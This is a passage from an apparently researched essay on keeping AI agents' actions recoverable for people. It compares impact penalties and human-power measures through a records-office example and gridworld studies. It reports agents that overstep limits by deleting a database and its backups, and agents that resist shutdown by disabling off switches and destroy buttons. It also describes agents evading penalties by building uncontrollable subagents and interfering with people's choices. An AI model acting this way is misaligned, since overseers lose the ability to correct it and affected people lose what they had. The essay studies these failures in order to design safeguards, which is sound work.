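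An agent may also be willing to undo an action but unable to. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 695 publicly reported incidents involving AI agents, broadly defined to include chatbots. In one, an agent testing what it could do in a booking system removed another member from a waitlist. When someone asked it to reverse this, it reported that it could not restore the member's place.

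The member who lost the place had no connection with the agent or its user. A well-designed agent should often refuse instructions from strangers, who could otherwise order it to change other people's files. The probability that it complies with a request from a customer whose details are in the converted records may therefore be close to 0 by design. Being able to ask the agent mainly helps users and overseers, unless someone gives bystanders a separate way to request a correction.

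An agent may also refuse its user's request for a repair, or comply and then undo the repair. If its task is still to put all records into the new format, it may treat the restored files as unfinished work and convert them again. Corrections can also fail to last for other reasons. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, falsely said that a German journalist had committed crimes he had reported on, and the correction lasted only three days.

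Among the 695 incidents, Wang and colleagues counted 152 in which nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or people, 60 in which people saw a failure but had no real chance to stop it, and 42 without an effective repair. These groups overlap. The counts show that each problem occurs in practice, but not how common it is, because the incidents come from public reports.

A check could take the agent's help into account by multiplying its return probability by the chance that people notice and the chance that the agent is available and complies. That last chance is hard to estimate, especially for an agent that has just made a mistake. To reduce dependence on the agent's cooperation, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system plan as if it might, with some small probability, start acting at random or even try to reduce people's power. Such an agent would have a reason to leave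 records that the office staff can handle without it.

### When people can recover and the agent cannot

The check can also fail when people can recover. Suppose the agent deletes the records instead of converting them, and the office keeps a nightly copy on a drive the agent cannot reach. The agent's return probability is 0, so the deletion fails the check.

The staff are much better off than they were after the conversion. Missing records are easy to notice, so suppose they notice at once with probability 0.99. Restoring the copy is routine, so suppose they succeed with probability 0.9 each day. Their chance of recovering within five days is then about 0.99, although they lose any work done since the last copy.

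A check of agent reversibility alone therefore blocks the deletion, even though the staff would almost certainly recover from it, and permits the conversion, even though they probably would not recover from that. Neither agent reversibility nor human recoverability implies the other.

A single change in permissions can increase reversibility for the agent while reducing recoverability for the people it affects. If the office gave the agent access to the backup drive, the agent could restore the records itself and would pass the check, but it could also damage the only copy. This is a realistic worry, since Wang and colleagues describe an incident in which a coding agent deleted a company's database together with its backups.

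Blocking the deletion may still be sensible, because the staff's copy could be faulty and restoring what was deleted would take work. But these reasons concern the reliability of the staff's repair and the effort it requires, which the agent's return probability doesn't measure.

### Who has described the gap

Several researchers have objected to measuring only the agent's abilities. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier work on side effects that considers only how an agent's actions affect its own future abilities, and they point out that other parties may have different abilities. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines harmful side effects by their effect on the agency of others.

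Heitzig and Potham write that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both measure what an agent's actions rule out, but "from the agent's perspective rather than measuring human capability". They propose measures that count what others can achieve, as do Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues.

At least one proposal adopted the agent's perspective deliberately. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, an essay that sets out attainable utility preservation, begins from the idea that a bad impact reduces "our ability to achieve our goals". The essay considers measuring what humanity can attain, but finds this complicated and uses the agent's attainable utilities as a proxy, which it says also produces more desirable behaviour. There is good reason to be wary of measuring human attainment directly, because a penalty for any change in what people can achieve would also discourage the agent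 from helping them.

The proxy works when the agent and the people lose the same options together, as when the agent smashes a machine that they both need and nobody can repair. It fails in the records office, where only the staff lose options.

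## What an agent is rewarded for when its own options are protected

A penalty based on the agent's own options misses some of what people lose. It can also give the agent a reason to act against people, for instance by blocking their choices or keeping itself switched on, or even to build a second machine that the penalty doesn't cover.

An agent has an incentive to do something if doing it would earn more reward. A trained agent may never discover this incentive, but the better it is at maximizing reward, the less we can count on that.

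### Stopping people's irreversible choices

An agent rewarded for keeping its starting state reachable loses reward when someone eats a meal that was on the table at the start, because eating is irreversible. It can avoid the loss by taking the food away. Krakovna uses this example to explain why rewarding an agent for preserving reversibility encourages it to prevent every kind of irreversible event, including those that people choose.

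Krakovna and colleagues later defined this incentive precisely. Their definition removes the task reward, so that the agent earns reward only for keeping options open, and compares other policies with a chosen baseline policy, such as doing nothing. There is an interference incentive if any other policy earns more than the baseline, since the agent has no task that could justify departing from it.

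Their smallest example has two states, which we can think of as a full plate and an empty one. If the agent does nothing, the plate becomes empty and nobody can refill it. The agent can also keep it full. Its reward depends on how well it could carry out an unknown future task, which requires a full plate with probability F₀ and an empty one with probability F₁. While the plate is full, the agent can still do either task, so preventing the meal earns more whenever

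F₀ > (1 − γ) · F₁

where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.9, the agent has a reason to stop the meal unless an empty plate is at least ten times as likely to be useful as a full one. With γ at 0.99, it has to be a hundred times as likely.

Krakovna and colleagues tested for interference in a gridworld sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent's task is to get to a goal square, and leaving the dish alone adds no steps. When the penalty compared the current state with the starting state, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish off the belt.

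A plain penalty for making the starting state unreachable did not have this effect, although Krakovna's earlier account had reported that it did. The starting state was out of reach whatever the agent did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and gave the agent no reason to interfere, but also no reason to avoid irreversible effects.

An inaction baseline deals with the problem more directly. The customer would have eaten the dish even if the agent had done nothing, so the agent loses nothing by letting it happen. With this baseline, all the penalties in the sushi test gave nearly ideal behaviour. In the later experiments on future tasks, the agent interfered once per episode on average without a baseline and never with one. When a neural network estimated the rewards, it interfered 0.64 times per episode without a baseline and 0.05 times with one. Krakovna and colleagues also proved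 that the baseline completely removes the incentive to interfere in a world without chance, but they left worlds with chance for later work.

Removing the reward for interference doesn't discourage interference that helps with the task. Suppose taking the dish would save the agent a few steps. Relative reachability counts only what the agent can no longer reach, and an agent holding the dish can probably put it back on the belt. The penalty is therefore small, even if the customer goes without lunch.

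The baseline also covers only what people would have done without the agent. Suppose an office agent drafts a letter and the manager decides to send it. If the agent had done nothing since the start, there would be no letter to send. Sending it therefore counts as a loss of options, which gives the agent a reason to stop the manager from sending it.

The same baseline can reward an agent for undoing its own success. In another test, the agent's task was to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt. Under several of the penalties, it collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. In an interview with Alex Turner on AXRP, the host Daniel Filan described a similar case in which an agent cures cancer and then kills as many people as cancer would have.

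The stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step, which removes the reason to put the vase back. It also makes the manager's decision part of the default once the letter exists. But everything else the agent has set in motion becomes part of the default too. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The program looks ahead and penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not the agent later closes it. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default, so the agent has no incentive to close the door. Turner acknowledged on AXRP that the stepwise baseline does not distinguish people responding to the agent from wind blowing through a door.

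### Keeping itself switched on

A switched-off agent cannot restore anything. Suppose the office agent has converted the records and has to keep its return probability above 0.95. Shutdown would reduce that probability to 0. If the check also applies to the agent's choice between allowing and preventing a shutdown, only preventing the shutdown passes the check.

An agent with no penalty may also resist shutdown, because it can't finish its task once it is off. So we need to know whether a penalty strengthens or weakens this incentive.

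Turner and colleagues built a gridworld to find out. The agent earns 1 for reaching a goal, but the episode ends early unless it disables an off switch within the first two steps. It can't both reach the goal and leave the switch working. The best outcome is therefore an unfinished task, and the score that the experimenters kept, which the agent never saw, subtracted 2 for disabling the switch. They tried ordinary learning, relative reachability, and several versions of attainable utility preservation:

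| Method | Compares the result with | Counts | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | nothing | nothing | disabled |
| Attainable utility, full version | doing nothing from this step on | gains and losses | left working |
| Attainable utility | doing nothing since the start | gains and losses | left working |
| Attainable utility | the starting state | gains and losses | disabled |
| Attainable utility | doing nothing for one step only | gains and losses | disabled |
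| Attainable utility | doing nothing from this step on | losses only | disabled |
| Relative reachability | doing nothing since the start | losses only | disabled |

The full version penalizes the agent for disabling its off switch because it compares the outcome with doing nothing, which leads to shutdown. Staying on greatly increases what the agent can achieve compared with being off, and the penalty counts gains as well as losses. If it counts only losses, the agent can disable the switch without penalty. If the comparison is with the starting state, when the agent was running, shutdown itself counts as a loss.

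The one-step version fails because it doesn't look far enough ahead. Suppose the only extra goal is to stay on, worth 1 per step, with γ at 0.996 as in the experiment. If the agent disables the switch now, it can collect 250. If it waits one step and then disables the switch, it can collect 249. After scaling, with λ at 0.67, that difference of 1 becomes a penalty of less than 0.003 for disabling the switch, while the main goal is worth 1. If the comparison continues until the shutdown happens, the two values are 250 and 0.

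An agent that looks ahead only ten minutes would therefore face almost no penalty for disabling a switch that people plan to use tomorrow.

The evidence on the starting state as a baseline conflicts. In a version of the same gridworld, Krakovna and colleagues found that the agent left the switch working under every penalty that used this baseline, probably because disabling the switch is irreversible. They agreed with Turner and colleagues about the baseline of doing nothing since the start. With that baseline, an agent penalized using relative reachability or attainable utility left the switch alone only if the penalty counted gains as well as losses. Even that finding did not hold in another gridworld, where interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. The results evidently depend on how the program represents shutdown, so I wouldn't be confident extending them to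 an office agent.

In both sets of experiments, shutdown was also going to happen whatever the agent did. People more often switch a machine off because of something it did. Nobody would have had a reason to switch off an agent that had done nothing since the start, so in that baseline the agent is still running. A shutdown after a mistake therefore counts as a loss, even under the version that passed the test. The stepwise baseline handles this case better, provided the program looks far enough ahead.

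Turner said on AXRP that he expected some versions to help people switch an agent off. He did not expect them to stop the agent from manipulating people into leaving it on, unless the manipulation was a way to gain power. He would not call a sufficiently capable agent of this kind corrigible. Measuring people's options instead doesn't automatically help, because an agent that protects human power may still disable its own destroy button if it expects to be useful.

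### Acting through another machine

Penalizing gains in the agent's ability discourages it from becoming more powerful, but not from building something else that is more powerful. Armstrong, who also devised the bucket example, showed this in a gridworld.

The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on a blue button. A red button serves only to measure the agent's power. The agent starts 8 moves from it, so with γ at 0.9 its attainable utility for reaching the red button is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. In the version whose baseline is doing nothing since the start, the agent is penalized whenever it is fewer than 8 moves from the red button, because its attainable utility is then above 0.43.

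The direct corridor to the blue button passes too close to the red one. With a heavy penalty, the agent's best route on its own is a winding corridor that takes 28 turns, which gives a discounted reward of 0.9²⁸, or about 0.05. But the agent can assemble a second robot, a subagent, from nearby parts. The subagent can take the direct corridor and reach the blue button in 9 turns. If building it takes 5 turns, the reward is 0.9¹⁴, or about 0.23. The agent earns more by building the subagent whenever construction takes fewer than 19 turns and incurs no penalty.

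When the subagent is one move from the red button, its attainable utility for reaching that button is 0.9. The original agent hasn't moved, so its own attainable utility is still 0.43 and the penalty is 0.

This works only if the subagent doesn't obey the agent. If the agent could tell the subagent to step on the red button, the agent's own attainable utility would rise to about 0.9 and the penalty would apply. The agent therefore does best by building a subagent it can't control, and the penalty doesn't require that anyone else can control it.

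The subagent still faces some limits in this version. If the direct route ran across the red button, the agent could have that button pressed just by waiting, so its attainable utility would rise. The stepwise baseline removes these limits. Once the subagent exists, the agent can do nothing forever, and the penalty is then zero because it compares the agent's action with doing nothing.

Relative reachability holds up better when its baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the start. Because it penalizes losses of reachability, the agent can't avoid the penalty by giving up its own reach. But it still protects the agent's options, which the subagent can leave intact while taking options away from people.

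We might add the subagent's abilities to the penalty, but then the program would have to recognize subagents. Armstrong compares a robot programmed to go straight with a boulder rolling down the corridor. Neither can turn towards the red button, and it is hard to say why only the robot should count as a subagent. The agent may not need a second machine if it can disable its own ability to turn while walking. It could then go down the direct corridor itself without ever becoming able to reach the red button.

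### Penalizing gains at the agent's own task

Turner replied by changing the extra goal. An agent usually gains power in order to do better at its own task, so he proposed measuring its ability at that task instead of at an unrelated one such as reaching a red button. The revised penalty is

λ · max( V_a − V_∅, 0 ) / ( V(s) − Q(s, ∅) )

V(s) is the most task reward the agent could collect from its current state s. V_a is the average of V over the states that might follow action a, and V_∅ is the average if the agent does nothing for a step. Q(s, ∅) is the most reward the agent could collect if it first did nothing for a step, so the divisor is the reward it loses by waiting one step. The formula does not count reward that the agent collects immediately or losses of ability.

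The revised penalty prevents the original trick, in which the agent could hold its ability to reach the red button constant while becoming much better at reaching the blue one. The agent can't become better at its own task without raising its measured ability at that task. In the off-switch gridworld, the agent left the switch working whenever λ was above 0.125 under the revised penalty, whereas the earlier one-step version required a λ above 1.

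But ordinary progress also makes an agent better able to finish its task. Suppose the agent is nine moves from the blue button and γ is 0.9. Under this formula, each move except the last adds a penalty of about 1.1λ. After discounting, the total penalty makes standing still the better choice unless λ is below about 0.07. Below that value, the agent goes straight to the button, much as it would with no penalty.

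Armstrong also found a way around the revision. The agent can program the subagent to waste one turn if construction finishes on time, and to start immediately if construction finishes a turn late. The subagent reaches the blue button at the same time either way. A turn spent building leaves the agent no better able to do its task than a turn spent idle, so the penalty for building is 0. Afterwards the agent does nothing, and the penalty stays at 0. Turner largely accepted the underlying objection that an agent can undermine the measure by restricting its own future actions.

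### Does limiting the agent's power protect people?

Filan raised the central objection with Turner on AXRP. A broken vase seems bad because its owner can no longer use it, regardless of what the robot has lost. Turner answered that a robot's possible actions are much easier to specify than a person's. He also argued that people can lose only so much if they can still correct the robot and it can still do what they want.

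That limit depends on both conditions, and the first often fails in the records office. Turner agreed that the method implicitly relies on that condition. He also noted that a robot's ability may not match a person's even for the same goal, since a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than its owner.

His broader argument about catastrophes is that most goals are easier to achieve with more resources and control, so an agent with the wrong goal tends to take these from people. An agent with no incentive to gain power has little reason to take it from anyone, so people keep most of their options even though the agent has no model of what they want.

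The first step of this argument has some support. Turner described results showing that, when an agent must choose between two separate sets of outcomes, most goals favour the larger set. He also described an exception, in which an agent can teleport everywhere on Earth except one spot. Upgrading its teleporter would give it more power, but for most destinations it does better to go at once. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that there is at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. He doubts how much this claim helps with prediction, because we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give. A penalty on power needs some ranking of this kind.

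Even if the first step is right, people can lose options without the agent gaining any. The coding agent that deleted a company's database and its backups did not become more powerful by doing so. Turner's revised penalty does not apply to a deletion that makes the agent no better at its task.

If the new format makes the agent faster at its work, the revised penalty counts against converting the records, which helps the staff. If the agent handles both formats equally well, the penalty is 0, even though the staff lose just as much. The penalty protects people best when the agent gains exactly what they lose, as when it takes over an account and locks the owner out.

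Turner had become less optimistic about using such penalties to contain very capable systems. He expected competing companies to keep raising the amount of impact they allowed an agent to have, even if they could control it reliably. He still saw a practical use for the penalties in stopping robots from breaking things.

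## Judging actions by the goals people can still attain

A penalty on the agent's own options protects people only if the agent and the people lose those options together. An alternative is to measure what the people can still do. Nobody knows exactly what they will want, so three proposals consider a set of goals a person might have and estimate how well that person could achieve each one after the agent has acted. The proposals differ in whether an agent may make one goal unattainable if it makes another attainable, and this matters a great deal for recovery.

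### Non-obstruction

In 2020 Turner applied attainable utility to people instead of the agent. An AI system is non-obstructive for a set of goals S if switching it on leaves a person at least as able to achieve every goal in S as leaving it off:

V_P(on | pol(P), π_AI) ≥ V_P(off | pol(P), π_AI) for every goal P in S

Each goal P gives a score to every possible outcome. The person follows the policy pol(P) when pursuing P, the AI follows the policy π_AI, and V_P is the score the person can expect over a reasonable period, such as a year.

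Turner illustrates this with a game in which a person decides whether to switch on an AI. If it stays off, the person chooses between donuts and dogs. If it goes on, the AI chooses between pancakes, donuts and dogs. Suppose the person values dogs at 10, pancakes at 5 and donuts at 2. With the AI off, they choose dogs and get 10. If the AI's policy is to choose pancakes, switching it on gives them only 5, so the AI obstructs their goal. Someone who likes pancakes best is better off with the AI on, because they can't get pancakes without it.

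Changing the AI's choice doesn't solve the problem. Whether it always chooses dogs or always chooses donuts, it obstructs everyone who prefers the other. The AI has one policy, whereas the person's policy depends on what they want. To avoid obstructing people with different tastes, the AI has to leave them some control, for instance by making pancakes available and letting the person choose.

The inequality uses what the person would actually do, given their skill and knowledge. In the records office, the staff can certainly send the auditor the old-format records if the agent stays off. If the agent is switched on and converts the records, their chance of sending them falls to 0.54 with the agent's help, or 0.06 without it. The agent obstructs this goal in both cases, and its own near-perfect return probability doesn't change that.

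The test also detects some manipulation. If an AI shopping assistant gets someone to buy blue shoes no matter what they wanted beforehand, it keeps them from satisfying most of the preferences they might have had.

Turner sees corrigibility mainly as a way to achieve non-obstruction, but an AI can have either one without the other. An AI that accepts every correction may still obstruct people's goals if it acts too fast for anyone to correct it in time. Another may give people money and then shut itself off permanently, which obstructs few goals even if nobody could ever have corrected it.

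Turner intends non-obstruction as a way of thinking about AI systems, not as something an AI should calculate. Nobody can work out what a person would do for every possible goal. The meaning of "off" is unclear if people would respond by switching on a different AI, so Turner suggests imagining what they could achieve by their own efforts over, say, a month. The set S also has to exclude some goals, since every AI obstructs the goal that nobody ever switches on an AI.

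The inequality can also be too strict. Suppose a person doesn't know which of two goals they will settle on. An AI could give them information that lowers their prospects for one goal by 1 point and raises their prospects for the other by 10. Most people would want the information, but the inequality would forbid the AI from giving it. Turner accepted this objection and suggested tolerating small losses. If the AI only had to preserve 98% of what people could otherwise attain, it could often give such information, but it still couldn't convert the records.

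A more serious difficulty is that someone has to estimate pol(P). If the estimate overrates people's skill, an AI can pass the test while leaving them in a position where only an expert could avoid disaster.

### Adding other people's prospects to the reward

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues turn concern for others into a reward that an agent can learn from. While the agent works, it receives its ordinary reward r₁, multiplied by a weight α₁. When it finishes in some state s′, it also receives

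γ · α₂ · F(s′)

where F scores the prospects of whoever acts next, and α₂ determines how much they count. The weights are called caring coefficients. To calculate F, the agent needs a collection of value functions V, each with a probability P(V). V(s′) is the total reward that someone can expect from s′ onwards. The value functions may belong to different people or represent different guesses about one person.

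F can take three forms:

| Form | F(s′) |
|---|---|
| Average | Σ P(V) · V(s′) |
| Worst case | the lowest V(s′) among all V with P(V) above 0 |
| No negative change | Σ P(V) · min( V(s′), V(s₀) ) |

Here s₀ is the agent's starting state. Because of the minimum in the last form, the agent gains nothing by improving someone's prospects beyond their starting level, but loses reward if it worsens them.

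Suppose an agent has finished with a shared tool. Three colleagues are equally likely to need it next, and each loses 1 point for every step it takes to fetch it. The agent can leave the tool in three places:

| Where the agent leaves the tool | Steps for each colleague | Average | Worst case | No negative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| where it found it | 2, 6, 8 | −5.3 | −8 | **−5.3** |
| beside one colleague's desk | 4, 1, 9 | **−4.7** | −9 | −6.3 |
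| in the middle of the room | 5, 5, 5 | −5 | **−5** | −6.3 |

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested a gridworld where agents take turns playing with a doll, and found that where the agent left the doll depended on how it took the other agents into account. When it considered the average effect on them, it left the doll near most of them. When it considered the worst case, it left the doll where the longest walk was as short as possible. When the rule was to make no agent worse off, it left the doll where it was, because moving it would have made one agent worse off.

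The "no negative change" form therefore comes closest to protecting what people already had. But it still lets the agent harm someone in one way and help them in another, as long as their total expected reward doesn't fall.

The experiment with the single factory key, described earlier, tested how large α₂, the weight on others, needs to be. It uses Craft-World, a gridworld modelled on the game Minecraft. Two agents must each collect wood, a hammer and the key, make a box in the factory, and leave. In one version they arrive one after the other, and the first learns from the average form of the reward. With α₂ at 0, the first agent leaves with the key. With a small α₂, it returns the key before leaving. With a larger α₂, it leaves the key near the door where the next agent will enter and carries extra materials to the factory for it. The agents' combined reward is highest at a middle value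 of α₂, because above that value the first agent gives up more than the second gains.

The scores given earlier come from a version in which both agents work at the same time and the second follows fixed rules. Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by 1 point and raises the second's by 90, so when α₁ is 1, returning it is worthwhile if α₂ exceeds about 0.011. If α₂ is above 1, the first agent waits and lets the second agent use the key before it does. This swaps their scores and leaves the total unchanged.

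This is encouraging because a designer need not get the weight exactly right to prevent a large harm that is easy to avoid. But the agent has to know that the other agent needs the key. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest that designers might obtain realistic value functions by observing the surroundings, running simulations or asking many people, but give no further detail. They warn that an agent with the wrong value functions may seem to protect people's wellbeing when it does not.

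Adding up rewards also requires putting them on a common scale. In a gridworld example, one agent loses 20 points whenever anyone walks through its garden. If the acting agent gives this loss a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take a longer route. The acting agent's choice depends on how strongly the garden's owner objects and on how the program converts that objection into points.

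The timing of the reward can also cause trouble, because an agent that expects a penalty for the state it leaves behind may prefer never to finish. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the agent will finish if it is penalized for every step, future rewards are not discounted, and some policy always reaches an end. Many real tasks do not meet these conditions, and people don't usually wait for an agent to finish before they act.

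### Counting the goals a person can attain

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) avoids the problem of scale by scoring every goal with a number between 0 and 1. The formulas below follow a revised derivation that Heitzig and Potham published in August 2026.

A goal g is a set of states in which a person has what they want. The person's goal-attainment capability in state s is

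C_g(s) = 1 if s is in g

C_g(s) = γ · E[ C_g(s′) ] if s is not in g and the world can still change

C_g(s) = 0 if everything has ended without reaching g

where s′ is the next state, and E and γ are again an average over chance and a discount factor. Applying the middle line repeatedly shows that C is the probability of attaining the goal, with later successes counting for less.

C is nearly the same as the reachability formula given earlier, but that formula takes the maximum over all policies. C instead uses a prediction of what a person with goal g would do, mistakes included, together with predictions about other people and the agent's own policy. Heitzig and Potham start from a set of requirements, for example that C must be 0 exactly when the person has no chance of attaining the goal. Many formulas meet these requirements, and they acknowledge choosing the simplest.

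They then combine a person's capabilities into one number, individual power:

I(s) = log₂ Σ_g C_g(s)^ζ

The sum runs over all the goals the person might have, and ζ (zeta) is a number greater than 1.

The formula's shape follows from several requirements. The names of the goals must not matter, and a goal that is equally attainable in two states must not affect which state ranks higher. These two requirements make I a function of a sum, F(Σ f(C)). An unattainable goal must add nothing, so f(0) = 0. Multiplying every capability by the same factor, as a delay does, must not change the ranking, so f must be a power, f(C) = C^ζ, apart from a constant factor.

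Heitzig and Potham also want reliability to count. Moving some capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one should increase power, which requires ζ to be above 1. If a person's situation consists of two unrelated parts, their power in the two parts should add up. The chance of attaining a goal in both parts is the product of the separate chances, so the sums multiply too, and taking the logarithm turns their product into a sum.

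With base-2 logarithms, someone who can attain any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits, so a choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses has four possible outcomes, but the person can attain each with a probability of only ½. With ζ = 2, the sum of the squared probabilities is 4 × ¼ = 1, which gives 0 bits.

The argument for setting ζ to 2 is that it puts full control and pure chance equally far from zero. A person who can bring about any of k outcomes has log₂ k bits. If chance alone decides between these outcomes, each with probability 1/k, the formula gives (1 − ζ) · log₂ k, which equals −log₂ k only when ζ is 2. This symmetry is neat, but it doesn't show that people value reliability to exactly this degree.

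### The records office, measured in bits

Suppose the office staff might have any of three goals for the next five days: to give the auditor the records in the old format, to correct an entry in the old-format records, or to keep every record safe. Before the conversion, they can attain all three with certainty. With ζ at 2 and no discounting, their power is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

The conversion doesn't endanger the records, so the last goal keeps a capability of 1. The other two require someone to restore the old format. Using the probabilities from the earlier example, the staff's power is:

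| Situation | Capability for each old-format goal | Individual power |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conversion | 1 | 1.58 bits |
| After it, with the agent's help | 0.54 | 0.66 bits |
| After it, without the agent's help | 0.06 | 0.01 bits |

With help, for example, the sum is 1 + 0.54² + 0.54², or 1.58, and its logarithm is 0.66. (The sum happens to resemble the number of bits before the conversion, but the two are unrelated.)

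The staff lose more than half their power if the agent helps and nearly all of it if the agent does not. C depends on the policy that the program assigns to the agent, so an agent that predicts it will cooperate calculates the staff's power as 0.66 bits. The figure falls to 0.01 bits if the staff shut the agent down or it ignores them. If the calculation assumes the agent's help, measuring people's power does not remove the need to trust the agent.

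Notice and training do raise the measure. If the agent announces the conversion and helps on request, the staff's chance of restoring the records is 0.90 and their power is 1.39 bits. If the staff get notice and training but no help, the chance is 0.83 and their power is 1.25 bits.

Heitzig and Potham mostly study an agent that tries to increase people's power, but they also suggest using power as a constraint. An action would be allowed only if people's long-term power were not expected to fall. This constraint could replace the agent's return probability. For these three goals, it would block the conversion whether or not the agent helps.

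But under this check, gains on some goals can offset losses on others. Suppose the new format lets the staff do two things they couldn't do before, search all the records at once and share them with a partner office. Without the agent's help, the sum after the conversion is then 3.007, and the staff's power rises from 1.585 to 1.588 bits. The conversion now passes even though the staff have almost no chance of sending the auditor what is due in five days. Non-obstruction would still reject it if the auditor's request is among the goals in S.

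This follows from the requirement that the names of the goals not matter. For general wellbeing, new opportunities may reasonably make up for old ones. But recovery means getting back something in particular, and having many other opportunities may not help.

The result also depends on how finely someone divides the goals. Suppose the list includes ten slightly different versions of keeping the records safe, none of them affected by the format. Power without help is then log₂ 12, or 3.58 bits, before the conversion and 3.32 bits after it. The measured loss falls from 1.57 bits to 0.26, although nothing has changed for the staff. Heitzig and Potham recognize this danger and offer an alternative that treats every possible state as a goal. That removes the need to write a list, but the designer still decides how much detail a state contains, which affects how many variants each goal has.

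### Opening doors and asking twice

The 2025 paper tests the approach in a small gridworld. A locked door separates a simulated person from the square they want to reach. The robot doesn't know which square that is and treats every open square as a possible goal. The program first learns how the person would head for each square, then trains the robot to increase the person's power. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

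The robot learned to help without guessing what the person wanted. But the experiment used one map and one simulated person, and there was little in that world to damage. It shows that the measure can lead an agent to create options, but leaves open whether the measure would prevent an agent from destroying them. Heitzig and Potham examine that question mainly through mathematical examples.

One example concerns confirmation. A person wants the robot to do either A or B, but gives the wrong answer with probability ε each time. The robot chooses a number k and acts only after receiving the same answer k times in a row. If the answers differ, the process starts again. The person's capability for the action they want is

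C = γᵏ · p / (1 − γᵏ · q)

where p = (1 − ε)ᵏ is the probability that all k answers are right, and q = 1 − p − εᵏ is the probability that they are mixed.

With γ at 0.99 and an error rate of 10%, C is 0.891 for k = 1, 0.964 for k = 2 and 0.958 for k = 3. C is highest at k* = 2, so the robot takes an order and asks for one confirmation. This reduces the chance that it ends up doing the wrong thing from 10% to about 1.2%. More questions would reduce that chance further, but the delay would lower C by more than the extra accuracy would raise it.

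The 2025 version gives k* = 3 for the same numbers, because it doesn't discount the time taken by the successful round of questions. With the 2026 formula and an error rate of 1%, the robot obeys at once. The prediction that an agent will sometimes ask questions seems more dependable than the exact number of questions predicted.

The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent, but a manager who doesn't realize that the new format will lock out the staff will probably confirm the order every time. A and B have equal stakes in this example, so k* doesn't increase when a mistake would do more damage. Another reason to delay an irreversible action, according to Heitzig and Potham, is that the person keeps the power to choose until the robot acts. But the robot must eventually obey, or the person could never attain the goal.

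They also predict that the robot will make binding commitments, because people can plan better if they know how it will respond. They prove that, with one perfectly rational person whose goals don't depend on whether the robot commits itself, the robot does at least as well by committing to the policy it would have followed anyway. In the office, a binding commitment to restore any record on request would give the staff a better reason to count on the agent's help, but something outside the agent would have to make it binding.

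### Pause and destroy buttons

An agent that values human power may still resist being switched off. In Heitzig and Potham's example, a robot helps one person and controls whether two buttons work, one to pause the robot and one to destroy it. The person can attain more goals while the robot is active. Each working button also adds to the person's options, since they might want to use it.

In the paper's numerical illustration, the person's options score 100 with the robot's help and 90 without it, each working button adds 1, and the robot's discount factor is 0.99. Enabling the pause button adds 1 point at every step but subtracts 10 for each step the robot spends paused, so it is worthwhile if the robot expects to be paused less than about a tenth of the time. The full calculation puts the limit at about one step in 11.

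Destruction subtracts 10 points at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.99, all future steps together count as much as about 100 undiscounted steps, so one press subtracts roughly 1,000 points. Leaving the destroy button working also adds only 1 point per step. The robot therefore leaves it working only if it expects the person to press it less than about once in 1,000 steps. Heitzig and Potham conclude that, for most settings, the robot allows a pause and disables the destroy button.

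These numbers depend on the units. The 2026 paper describes the scores as bits, but its calculation treats them as effective numbers of goals, the quantity inside the logarithm. A difference of 10 bits would mean losing all but about a thousandth of one's options. If the scores were bits and the formula's exponents were 1, the robot would keep the pause button only if it expected to be paused for less than about one step in 1,000.

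More importantly, the example assumes that the robot always increases the person's power, so destroying it is always a loss, apart from the value of having the choice. But people usually want to destroy a machine because they think it is doing harm. If the robot wrongly believes it is helping, it will disable the button in exactly the situation people installed it for.

### Planning for failure

Heitzig and Potham's remedy for dependence is to make the robot plan for its own failure. In the milder of two versions, the designer adds a small probability at every step that the robot stops working and does nothing, either for a while or from then on.

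Suppose the office agent will announce the conversion and has time for only one further task. It can prepare to restore the records on request, which gives the staff a chance of 0.90, or train them to do it themselves, which gives them 0.83. Without its help or any training, their chance would be 0.10. If the agent assumes that it will always be available, it prefers to keep the staff dependent on it. Training becomes the better choice once the assumed probability that the agent will be gone exceeds 8.75%. The remedy therefore depends heavily on the probability the designer chooses.

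The stronger version adds a probability that the robot becomes permanently corrupted. The calculation reverses the sign of human power after the corruption, so the robot plans as if its corrupted self will try to make people as powerless as possible. This gives the robot a reason to limit what its corrupted self could do, for instance by keeping backups where that self cannot reach them.

The same assumption should make a destroy button more valuable, because people could use it against a corrupted robot. Heitzig and Potham don't calculate how likely corruption would have to be before the robot left the button working. In their example, the robot can also disable the button whenever nobody has pressed it. A corrupted robot could do this at its first opportunity, so people would need to protect the button from the robot even if an uncorrupted robot would leave it working.

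### Predicting people and managing their beliefs

All three proposals need a model of how people act on their goals. In the records example, the staff without help have only a 2% chance of restoring the records on any day, so their power is 0.01 bits. If the program wrongly assumes 30%, it calculates 0.58 bits, which is close to the figure with the agent's help, and it would greatly underestimate how much the staff depend on the agent. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, especially of human behaviour, and they call for independent attempts to find such faults.

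An accurate model of people also has dangers, because an agent that can predict how people's beliefs affect their actions may find it useful to change those beliefs. Heitzig and Potham give an example with two people, each of whom can cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each attains their goal with probability ¾. If only one cooperates, the cooperator's chance is ⅓ and the defector is certain to succeed. If both defect, each has a chance of ⅙.

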